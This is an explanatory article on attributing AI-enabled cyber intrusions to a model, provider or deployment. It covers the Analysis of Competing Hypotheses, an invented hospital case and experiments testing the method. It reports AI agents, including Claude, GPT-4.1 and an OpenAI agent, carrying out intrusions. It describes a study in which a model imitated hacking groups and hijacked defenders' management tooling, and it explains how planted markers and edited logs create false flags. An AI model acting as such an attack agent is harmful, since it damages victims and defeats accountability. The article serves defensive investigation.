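# Attributing an AI-enabled cyber-operation to a model or provider with the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses when evidence may be planted

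## What it means to attribute an intrusion to an AI model

In computer security, attribution means judging who or what carried out an attack. Attackers now use AI models to write malicious code, look for weak points and sometimes run most of an intrusion. Investigators find traces of this afterwards, such as a script with comments that read like a chatbot's or a username containing a model's name. Someone then also has to judge whose AI was used, so that the victim knows whom to contact and the company behind the model knows whether it has an account to close.

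Many of these traces are easy to forge, since anyone can, for example, choose a username. A trace that names or suggests a model or its supplier (a *marker*) is therefore easy to use in a *false flag*, an operation arranged so that investigators blame someone else. One defence is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure from the CIA analyst Richards Heuer in which an analyst compares all the evidence with all the rival explanations and tries to rule explanations out. The analyst first needs to know which claim is being tested, because "company X's AI did it" contains at least five claims.

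### Five claims in one sentence

1. Someone used AI in the operation at all.
2. The AI was a particular model family, or a particular version within it.
3. A particular *provider* served the model. The provider is the organisation that runs a model and serves it to users, and it may not be the one that built it.
4. A particular *deployment* ran the model: one account, one company's internal test, one copy on a rented server.
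5. A particular person or organisation is answerable for what happened.

In an invented case, a hospital discovers that someone has copied its patient database. Police seize the server behind the attack and find session logs of an AI issuing the commands, so the claim of AI use is true. The attack code carries a comment crediting Heron, a model built by a firm called Northlake, but the attacker may have pasted that comment in while running a different model. If the model was Heron, Northlake could still find nothing in its records because the attacker rented Heron from a cloud company that resells it. Naming Northlake as the provider would then be wrong, even though the model was identified correctly. If the cloud company keeps no prompts and can't tell which customer was connected to the seized server, the account stays unknown. If it can tell, the account might belong to a dental supplier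 that had no part in the attack because someone had stolen its access key.

Reported cases already show these problems. *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online ledger of such cases, lists thefts from May 2024 onwards of cloud credentials for running models. An intrusion can also involve more than one model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) cites a lone operator who broke into several Mexican government bodies using both Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, and GPT-4.1, a model from its rival OpenAI. Sometimes it is unclear whether an AI was involved at all. After malicious packages flooded the software registry RubyGems in May 2026, researchers linked them to OpenAI's agents. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI confirmed use of the platform but had not verified the malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that an AI had written anything.

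Researchers have long split attribution into separate questions. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine, the person pressing the keys and the party ultimately responsible, and says that which of them matters depends on the decision-maker's goals. For AI-initiated operations between states, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly separates whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and holds that a finding on one does not entail a finding on another. Commercial AI requires a further split at the machine level, because the machine, the model and the service that connects them may belong to three different organisations.

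### Where the records are

A model, as the term is used here, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text, the prompt, into another. Most customers never have a copy of the parameters. They send prompts through an API, an interface by which one program calls another, and attach a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can send prompts billed to that account, so activity on the dental supplier's account is weak evidence that the supplier was responsible for it.

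A model can only break into a network as part of an *agent*, which is a model with software around it that passes it a goal, runs the commands it returns and feeds the results back as the next prompt. That software usually runs on a machine the operator controls, so the evidence is split between the victim and the model's provider. The victim has the commands, source addresses and network traffic, none of which identifies the provider or the account. The provider has the prompts, outputs and account details, but can't see what the commands did after they left its systems. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap and point out that neither side can close it alone. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, the intrusion was attributed only once the two companies' separate investigations connected.

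Provider records are the obvious place to look for the deployment. Whether they exist depends on how the attacker reached the model.

| Route to the model | Who may hold prompts and outputs | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default; no time at all for customers with zero data retention |
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days by default; at least 30 for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, with some exceptions |
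| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 through Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Up to 30 days, with some exceptions |
| Claude Opus 4.8 through Amazon's cloud | The customer, if it switched logging on | As the customer chooses |
| An open-weight model from a hosting company | The host | By the host's own policy |
| An open-weight model on the attacker's machine | The attacker | Until the attacker deletes them |

The periods for direct customers come from OpenAI's developer documentation and two Anthropic help pages, *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*. Both companies can keep material longer where the law or a misuse investigation requires it. If the provider keeps conversations for only thirty days, a victim who notices the intrusion in week six may find that the conversation has already been deleted. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026),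 the company keeps neither prompts nor responses from eligible customers once it has processed a request. OpenAI treats account, usage and billing data as a separate category, so a record that somebody called the model may last longer than any record of what they asked.

Resale makes it harder to attribute an intrusion to a provider. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, offers it on Bedrock, where the model runs inside an account that its developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS is then the provider, and Anthropic could search its own logs and find nothing even though the attacker used its model. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes storing only the traffic that automated classifiers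 flag, so finding no record there may mean only that the classifiers missed the attack. Customers can keep their own logs of prompts and outputs, but they have to turn logging on, which an attacker won't do.

The date also matters, because even the right company will give a true but useless answer if the investigator asks about the wrong month. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers could use the new model only if they let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days. By November, AWS's *Data retention* described that sharing mode as a legacy setting and said AWS passes no content to developers.

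Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. Some people use these models through a hosting company, which has accounts and may have logs, like any other provider. An attacker who runs one on their own hardware is also the provider. An analyst might then identify the model with little doubt but have no outside provider to ask who used it.

### Attribution before AI, and what a shared model changes

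*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, analysts ask how the intrusion worked: how the attacker got in, what code was used, and which servers sent it instructions. At the operational level, they combine technical findings with other information to form competing hypotheses about the attack's overall design and the kind of attacker who could have mounted it. At the strategic level, they ask who did it and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic, because forensic traces can show how someone got in but rarely reveal a motive. Rid and Buchanan also argue that attribution comes in degrees, contrary to the common view that a case is either solved or unsolved, and that its quality depends on the time and skill available and on how careful the adversary was.

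One of their examples moves from an online handle to a person and then to an organization. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike noticed the handle "cpyy" in a series of coordinated breaches and used registration data to connect it to a man named Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's online album, some showing military hats, then led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

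Much of this evidence comes from human habits. US prosecutors described how five Chinese officers switched off their control servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Analysts of the Careto spyware suspected Spanish speakers because of the slang in its file names. Rid and Buchanan warn that timing and language are both easy to fake, and they explicitly mention false flags. An AI agent weakens such clues even when nobody is faking them, because it can work at any hour and write its comments in whatever language it is prompted to use.

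The five claims about AI don't match the three levels neatly. A provider that spots abuse on its own service starts with the account, so it knows the model and the deployment before anyone has found a victim, but it may never learn who was using the account. The AI Incident Database entry for an espionage campaign that came to light in September 2025 shows this pattern. It lists Anthropic as the system's developer and an unknown Chinese state-sponsored entity as its deployer.

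The bigger change is that a model is a shared tool. Rid and Buchanan had already noticed that a code module's value as a clue depends on how rare it is. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the later spyware Duqu shared key modules that were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. A popular commercial model is too common to support that kind of inference. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and says these were only the subset of its bans in that period with enough detail to assess. Thousands of unconnected attackers may be using the same model in the same week, so knowing that an attacker used Claude narrows the list of suspects very little.

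Using an AI model may also blur the clues that used to separate the suspects. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the published profiles of five known hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and had it attack two simulated networks with AI defenders. It broke into the enterprise network in all ten attempts but failed to take the military one in all ten. In the successful runs, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques it used appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. So a prompt can supply a good part of a group's recognisable style. This doesn't show that an experienced analyst would name the wrong group, because the figure measures overlap with a list of techniques, many of which hacking groups share.

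In eight of the ten successful runs in the same experiments, the agents took over Velociraptor, the defenders' own tool for managing computers, and used it to send commands. This behavior did not come from any of the profiles. It may not be a signature of the model either, because Balassone and colleagues used only one attacking model, and any competent intruder who found Velociraptor on that network might have done the same.

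### How many cases there are

*AI Hacking Incidents* gives the best sense of how many AI-enabled operations there have been. As of 17 November 2026, it listed 289 operations since January 2023 in which a publisher states or credibly suspects the use of AI: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 so far in 2026. The AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran on its own in 25. The collection includes voice clones and fake video calls, so only some of the 289 are intrusions into computer systems.

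Each entry is graded on the strength of the evidence that AI was used. In the 146 "confirmed" operations, the model's provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that AI was used and has evidence such as provider telemetry, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from artefacts such as code that looks machine-written. The remaining 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin or second-hand, or rests on one secondary source or the attacker's own boast.

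The grade "confirmed" applies only to the claim that someone used AI, which is the lowest of the five claims. Only 119 of the 289 entries name a model, so even if all 119 were confirmed cases, 27 confirmed operations would still have no named model.

Corroboration is even more limited. Two or more independent publishers reported 57 of the operations, a single publisher reported 201, and the other 31 are known only through an incident database. When the single publisher is the provider, outsiders usually cannot check the account-level evidence because only the provider has it.

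The ledger counts published reports, as its compilers state, so it omits any attack that nobody wrote up. The gap is probably large. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts come from one company and about one year, while the ledger has 289 entries for the whole world since 2023, although an account is not the same thing as an operation. The missing cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. Providers find misuse on their own services and publish some of it, but an attacker running an open-weight model on a private machine never appears in a provider's telemetry. Commercial models may therefore dominate public reports partly because their providers monitor them.

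## How the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

In the invented hospital case, the attack code contains a comment crediting Heron, so an investigator might start by suspecting that the attacker used Heron through Northlake, the company that built it. Other findings would then seem to confirm the suspicion, even if they fit other explanations equally well. For example, the commands arrived too fast for a person to have typed them, but this would be true whether the attacker used Heron through Northlake, rented Heron from the cloud company, or used another model and typed the comment in by hand.

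Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses the term satisficing for accepting the first answer that seems good enough. An analyst who works this way starts with a favourite explanation, looks for information that supports it and stops once there is plenty. Most of that information may fit other explanations equally well, and nobody has tried to refute those. The text is chapter 8 of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles from 1978 to 1986. In a talk, *The Future of “Alternative Analysis”* (2007), Heuer recalled that he had developed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for analysing deception. He had researched and taught the deception practices of opposing intelligence services, according to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*.

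Few people can mentally weigh even three to five explanations against all the evidence, so Heuer has the analyst write the comparisons down.

### The eight steps

1. The analysts write down every hypothesis they can think of, preferably in a group with varied backgrounds, and only then choose which ones to examine. Heuer sets no correct number but thinks that more than seven may be unmanageable. Analysts can drop a hypothesis if there is positive evidence against it (it is disproved). If it merely lacks evidence in its favour (it is unproven), it stays on the list.
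2. They list the evidence, which includes their own assumptions and deductions. For each hypothesis they ask what they should expect to see if it were true, and they also write down anything expected that is missing.
3. They draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Taking one row at a time, they mark whether that item is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. If deception is a serious possibility, they can add a rating of how easily someone could have faked the item.
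4. They revise the matrix. They may add or reword hypotheses, or merge two that no evidence can separate. Items that don't help to choose between hypotheses go onto a separate list, as a record that somebody considered them.
5. They read down the columns and write a provisional ranking, looking first for reasons to reject each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it usually comes first. Analysts who disagree with the result should look for a factor they left out and add it, because Heuer wants the analyst to make the decision, not the matrix.
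6. They pick out the few items that drive the ranking and work out what would change if each were wrong, misleading or faked. This can mean going back to the original sources. The report should state which assumptions the conclusion depends on.
7. They report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones they rejected and why. Heuer notes that "probably true" can mean anything from a 55 to an 85 per cent chance, and asks analysts to be more specific.
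8. They list future observations that would change their minds. In the hospital case, one would be the cloud company finding matching requests in its logs. Writing this down in advance makes it harder to explain the observation away later.

The difference between unproven and disproved matters most when someone may be hiding something. Heuer's example is India's 1998 nuclear test, which surprised US intelligence. Shortly before it, analysts had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. But India had a good reason to hide its preparations. It had done little to hide them in 1995 and 1996, and the US had spotted them and pressed it to cancel. Heuer argues that analysts using his method would certainly have listed a concealed test as a hypothesis, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

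He advises anyone tempted to write "there is no evidence that" to ask first whether they could expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true. So if Northlake searches its records and finds nothing, the investigator needs to know whether the relevant records would still exist.

### Diagnosticity

Heuer considers step 3 perhaps the most important, and the one analysts are most likely to misunderstand. It assesses the *diagnosticity* of each item of evidence, meaning how well the item separates one hypothesis from another. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause one. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, add that a normal temperature may be more useful for telling the illnesses apart. Similarly, commands at machine speed are good evidence that the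 hospital's attacker used automation, but they don't show whose model it was.

Heuer ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them because an analyst can easily find many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. A long list of such facts is therefore weak evidence that the hypothesis is true, while one fact that clearly contradicts it may be enough to reject it. Heuer also thinks that people naturally give too much weight to evidence for their existing view, so looking for contradictions helps correct this bias.

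This logic is strict only if the hypothesis makes the evidence impossible. In most investigations, "inconsistent" means something weaker, such as "unlikely" or "hard to explain".

### A small matrix

Suppose the hospital's investigators want to know who served the model. They consider three hypotheses:

- *Direct*: the attacker used Heron through Northlake's own service.
- *Resold*: the attacker used Heron through the cloud company.
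- *Local*: the attacker ran an open-weight model on hardware they controlled.

A plus sign means the item of evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, a minus sign means it is inconsistent, and a double minus means it is strongly inconsistent.

| Evidence | Direct | Resold | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests reached the hospital's network at machine speed | + | + | + |
| The session log on the seized server shows calls to Northlake's address | + | −− | −− |
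| Northlake finds no matching calls in its records | − | + | + |
| The seized server has no chips that could run a large model | + | + | − |

The first item fits every hypothesis, so it drops out at step 4. The session log is much more useful because a customer of the cloud company would normally call the cloud company's address, and an attacker with a local model would have no reason to call Northlake. Northlake's empty search counts only mildly against Direct because Northlake may already have deleted the records. The missing chips count only mildly against Local because the attacker could have run the model on another machine.

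If a double minus counts as two, Direct has one minus, Resold two and Local three. Direct comes first.

At step 6 the investigators ask which item the result depends on. Without the session log, Resold has no minuses while Direct and Local have one each, so Resold replaces Direct in first place. Removing either of the other two remaining items leaves Direct first. The case against Northlake therefore depends on the log, which the attacker could have edited because it was on a machine they controlled. The investigators should check the log first, perhaps by asking the company that hosted the server for its own traffic records.

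### From marks to probabilities

A *likelihood ratio* expresses diagnosticity as a number. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if another is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't favor either hypothesis. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more diagnostic the evidence is.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, has a simple form for comparing two hypotheses:

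odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H₁ and H₂ for the hypotheses and E for the evidence:

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)

Heuer himself comes close to using likelihood ratios at step 3, where he suggests that analysts could replace the marks with numbers by asking, for each cell, how likely they would be to see that item if that hypothesis were true. This probability is P(E given H), so dividing one cell by another in the same row gives a likelihood ratio. The forum essay *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* likewise treats Heuer's pluses and minuses as rough substitutes for exact likelihood ratios.

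In the hospital matrix, suppose a plus stands for a probability of 0.9, a minus for 0.3 and a double minus for 0.05. These figures are invented, and a real analyst would choose a probability for each cell. The session log then favours Direct over Resold by 0.9 / 0.05, or 18 to 1. Northlake's empty search favours Resold by 3 to 1, which is a ratio of ⅓ for Direct. The other two items have a ratio of 1. If Direct and Resold were equally likely at the start, the final odds are 18 × ⅓, or 6 to 1 in favour of Direct.

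| | Direct | Resold | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuses, all evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Relative odds, all evidence | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Minuses, without the session log | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative odds, without the session log | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the three hypotheses are equally likely at the start and are the only possibilities, the probability of Direct is about 82 per cent with the log and 20 per cent without it.

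An analyst filling in a cell can easily judge how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, instead of how probable the evidence is given the hypothesis. Pope and Jøsang repeat an example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elsässer of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. Krypton gas is a by-product of nuclear enrichment, so an analyst who hears of krypton detected in an oil-rich country may conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so an oil producer might well have some without an enrichment programme. The analyst has judged the probability of enrichment given krypton without asking how probable krypton would be if there were no enrichment.

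Stech and Elsässer thought that Heuer's method makes this mistake more likely and so makes analysts easier to deceive. Pope and Jøsang reply that Heuer's instructions are general enough to let analysts ask either question. Heuer's suggestion to fill in the cells with numbers is a better defence, because the analyst then estimates the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis in turn. But this prevents the krypton error only if the list of hypotheses includes a country with pipelines and no enrichment programme.

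### What the marks leave out

In the hospital matrix, the marks and the probabilities put the same hypothesis first, but they can disagree. Suppose Northlake's records are complete and recent, so that the chance of its search missing the attacker's calls is 3 per cent instead of 30. The odds of Direct against Resold become 18 × 0.03 / 0.9, or 0.6, so Resold leads by 5 to 3. An analyst could mark either 3 or 30 per cent with a single minus, leaving the matrix unchanged, because the method has no rule for when a single minus should become a double one. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) also criticise the vague criteria for calling evidence consistent or diagnostic.

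Counting minuses also ignores differences between the pluses. Suppose a comment crediting Heron appears in 20 per cent of attacks that use Heron and 2 per cent of attacks that use something else. An analyst might put a plus in both cells because anyone can type a comment. The comment then has no effect on the count, although it favours Heron by 10 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, evidence for one hypothesis is evidence against its rivals, so there is no general reason to give supporting evidence less weight.

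Heuer would accept part of this, since he calls the count "only a rough ranking" and tells analysts to go back and consider how much each item matters. Software can refine the count a little. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes how programs for the method combine ratings of consistency, credibility and relevance into an inconsistency score for each hypothesis. But a score built from inconsistencies still gives no credit for evidence that strongly supports a hypothesis, so an analyst needs likelihoods to use the Heron comment properly.

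#### The list and the starting odds

The result also depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Suppose an analyst adds a fourth to the hospital matrix: the attacker used a commercial model from a different company and edited the session log to name Northlake. This hypothesis gets no minuses, because the edit explains the log, Northlake has no records of a session it didn't serve, and the server didn't need special chips. With 0.9 in every cell, the new hypothesis comes out three times as likely as Direct.

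Anyone can word a hypothesis about planted evidence so that it fits all the evidence. If few attackers forge logs, the hypothesis should start with low odds, but a standard matrix doesn't include starting odds. Dhami and colleagues note that the method departs from Bayes' rule when the hypotheses are far from equally likely to begin with. If the forgery hypothesis started at a tenth of the probability of Direct, the final odds of forgery to Direct would be 3 to 10 instead of 3 to 1.

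Pope and Jøsang recommend equal starting probabilities for events that happen only once, so three hypotheses would get a third each and four would get a quarter each. Any reason to think one hypothesis is more likely goes into the model as evidence, where other people can see it and nobody counts it twice. The rarity of forged logs, for example, would have its own row. This is a sensible way to make assumptions visible, but the result then depends on how the investigators divide the hypotheses. If they split Resold into two hypotheses, one for each of two cloud companies, each of the four hypotheses starts at a quarter, and resale as a whole starts at a half instead of a third. With the same evidence as before, and the same likelihoods for both companies, the final probability of resale rises from about 14 to 24 per cent.

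Equal shares make sense only if exactly one hypothesis is true, so the list has to cover every possibility without overlaps. Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, questions whether "competing" hypotheses need to meet this condition, since Heuer's method seems to assess each one more or less separately. Overlaps are a practical problem in AI cases. In the break-ins at Mexican government bodies, for example, "the attacker used Claude" and "the attacker used GPT-4.1" were both true. An analyst who wants probabilities that add up to 1 would need a separate hypothesis for the use of both.

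#### Evidence from the same source

Multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the hospital example, assumes that the items of evidence are independent once a hypothesis is fixed. Suppose the investigators find a second file on the seized server, a command history that also shows calls to Northlake. Multiplying by another 18 would raise the odds of Direct over Resold from 6:1 to 108:1. But an attacker who edited the first file could easily have edited the second, so the two files may not be independent.

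The investigators should therefore ask how probable the second file is given the first. If the attacker used the cloud company and forged the log, there might be an 80 per cent chance that they changed the command history too. If the attacker really used Northlake, there might be a 90 per cent chance that the history would show it. The second file's ratio is then 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and the odds rise only to about 7 to 1. Counting minuses leads to the same mistake, because the second file would add another double minus to both Resold and Local. The simplest correction is to combine items that the same person could have forged into a single row.

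Pope and Jøsang's formal version doesn't solve this, because the analyst still judges each item in isolation and the method then combines the results as independent opinions.

It does deal with a different problem, which is that a single probability can't show how much the analyst knows. In subjective logic, the system they use, an *opinion* contains three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, determines how much of the uncertainty counts in favour of the statement:

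probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

Suppose two investigators are judging whether the session log is genuine. One has studied it closely and found equally strong evidence for and against, so she enters 0.5 for belief, 0.5 for disbelief and 0 for uncertainty. The other hasn't opened it and enters 0, 0 and 1. With a base rate of 0.5, both opinions give a probability of 50 per cent, but only the second shows that the log still needs to be examined. The system also calculates diagnosticity, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the analyst's judgements about evidence and hypotheses, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it.

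The calculations are too laborious to do by hand, and Pope and Jøsang's group built software for them. But more mathematics doesn't necessarily make a forged log less convincing. In a follow-up, Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006) say that how well a formal model resists deception depends partly on the choice of model and how it handles the reliability of sources.

#### Van Gelder's alternative

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (2012), in *Exploring new directions for intelligence analysis*, rejects the matrix more broadly. He thinks its drawbacks outweigh its virtues, and that this may partly explain why people teach the method far more often than they use it. One of his complaints is that it demands too many judgements, most of which contribute little. With seven hypotheses and thirty items of evidence, an analyst has 210 cells to fill in, and must complete a whole row before finding out it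 is useless.

Van Gelder also objects that an item of evidence on its own isn't consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis. The missing chips count against Local only if the attacker ran the model on the seized server. The cell shows a minus but not this assumption. Heuer tells analysts to list their assumptions as evidence, so this one could have its own row, but the matrix wouldn't show that the two rows depend on each other.

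A third objection is that the hypotheses form a flat list. Direct and Resold are both versions of "the model was Heron", and the comment in the code is evidence for that broader claim. In a matrix, the analyst has to enter the comment separately under each version.

Van Gelder's replacement is hypothesis mapping, which uses a diagram of boxes and arrows to connect a question to hypotheses, the evidence for them and the arguments about that evidence. The hospital's investigators could draw a box for Heron with branches below it for Direct and Resold, attach the comment to the Heron box, and attach the doubt about the comment to the comment. The map shows the reasoning better, but a row of pluses makes it easier to see that an item fits every hypothesis. Van Gelder (2009) says that the two methods have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

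Some researchers have looked at combining Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with argument mapping. Dstl describes turning the ACH matrix into an argument map, so that an analyst can add a challenge to a key item of evidence and see which hypotheses survive. Johansson, in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, finds it unclear how much of ACH or of Bayesian analysis an argument map should include.

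The matrix may be most useful when analysts disagree. Heuer reported in 2007 that many CIA users liked it best for understanding why they differed from colleagues, and that referring to it made the arguments less personal. Two investigators who disagree about Northlake could compare their matrices and find that they differ only on how likely it is that the attacker edited the session log.

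## What experiments show about the method

Researchers have seldom tested ACH in controlled experiments, although Heuer called it "a surprisingly effective, proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. One review found seven articles describing six experiments. It concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, though parts of it might help. According to a reader's notes on the review, posted on the annotation site Hypothesis, three of the six groups of participants included a total of 69 people with intelligence experience.

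That list omits the earliest test, which Robert Folker of the US Air Force published in 2000. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reports that his results led him to recommend more structured approaches to intelligence analysis. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls the same results mixed because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. Both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence.

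### Confirmation bias

Heuer wanted his method to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Cheikes and colleagues tested whether it does at MITRE, using a real case, the 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the US battleship Iowa. Their 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. The participants considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a sailor had planted a device.

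The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the explanations by how likely each seemed. Twelve filled in an ACH matrix as they read, while the other twelve rated the evidence only at the end. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

The measure of bias was the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. A correlation of 0 would mean earlier beliefs made no difference, and 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. Among people who had never worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

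ACH seemed to help beginners a great deal but not professionals. One likely reason is that the professionals were less biased to begin with, which left less to correct. But the result for beginners comes from only twelve people, seven with ACH and five without. The statistical test also counted each person nine times (three explanations in each of three rounds), which makes the result look more certain than it is. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) is a later journal report of the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

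Using ACH also didn't make people noticeably more willing to abandon their first choice. By the researchers' ratings, the full set of evidence favoured the friction explanation, but both groups still ranked ramming first after the last round.

A British experiment found no benefit from ACH. Its participants were seven people from UK intelligence and 39 staff and students from King's College London, according to the notes on Hypothesis. They used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British analysts, on a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received the evidence. The order could matter in the hospital case, where finding the Heron comment on the first day might influence how an investigator interprets everything found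 afterwards. With 46 participants, however, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

*The CACHE study* (2008) examined teams using software that let people share an ACH matrix online. Bias fell substantially among people who worked alone or in groups with mixed views, but it grew in groups whose members started out agreeing. Everyone in the experiment used ACH, so the improvement may not have come from the method. The difference between the groups is more useful for attribution, because a team whose members all already suspect Northlake may become more convinced by talking to one another.

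### Accuracy

Reducing bias is worthwhile only if it leads to better answers. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested whether ACH improves answers in an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to use ACH after a half-day of training and let the other half work however they liked.

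The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. They also had twelve clues, such as whether the man was employed, and knew how common each clue was in each tribe. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent for Dengo, 15 for Bango and 8 for Acanda.

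Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six in each group.

After the task, the analysts gave a probability for each tribe. On average, these differed from the Bayesian answers by 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 points in the other group. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but their sum averaged 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it. Both differences between the groups could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that ACH greatly improves accuracy, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

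ACH did have one clear benefit. The analysts rated how useful each clue was, and the researchers compared those ratings with how much the clue actually helped to identify the tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 for analysts who used ACH and 0.17 for those who didn't, so filling in the matrix seems to help people recognise diagnostic evidence. Within the ACH group, though, the people who were better at this were hardly any more accurate.

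The analysts' written work suggests where the benefit was lost.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve clues as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
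| Chose a tribe using only the evidence against each one | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Scored the clues consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The totals vary because the researchers could not assess every analyst on every point. ACH users were better at examining the evidence but much less likely to use the starting odds, which a standard matrix leaves out. They also ranked tribes as equally likely more often, with 20 of the 25 reporting at least one tie, compared with 3 of 16 in the other group. This is partly because ACH turns exact percentages into a few coarse ratings.

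Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides. A defender of ACH could fairly object that the experiment tested a half-followed version of the method, but that may be the version most organisations would get. Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also note that UK Defence Intelligence's own manual departs from ACH by having analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up all the scores.

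#### Are the tasks too neat?

Investigators rarely know exactly how common each clue is. Karvetski and Mandel tried to address this with a messier task, in which 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. For each of six suspects, the participants had a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, with reliability ratings.

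There were no exact percentages, so there was no single correct answer. The researchers asked participants in advance what probability they attached to each phrase and rating, then checked whether their later judgements fitted those figures. ACH gave no advantage on any of several such tests. In both groups, people's probabilities for the two possibilities tended to add up to more than 100 per cent, and people revised them less than Bayes' rule requires.

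Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is little reason to expect it to help with a harder one. This is a fair point about combining evidence, but it is less convincing about step 1, in which analysts think of the possible explanations, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses in all these tasks. Every untrained analyst in the tribe experiment listed all four tribes, which is unsurprising because the task named them. An investigator in the hospital case has no such list and may never think of a resold model or an edited log. Prompting people to look for such explanations could be the most useful part of ACH, and the tribe and graffiti experiments could not detect that benefit.

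### Correcting and averaging the estimates

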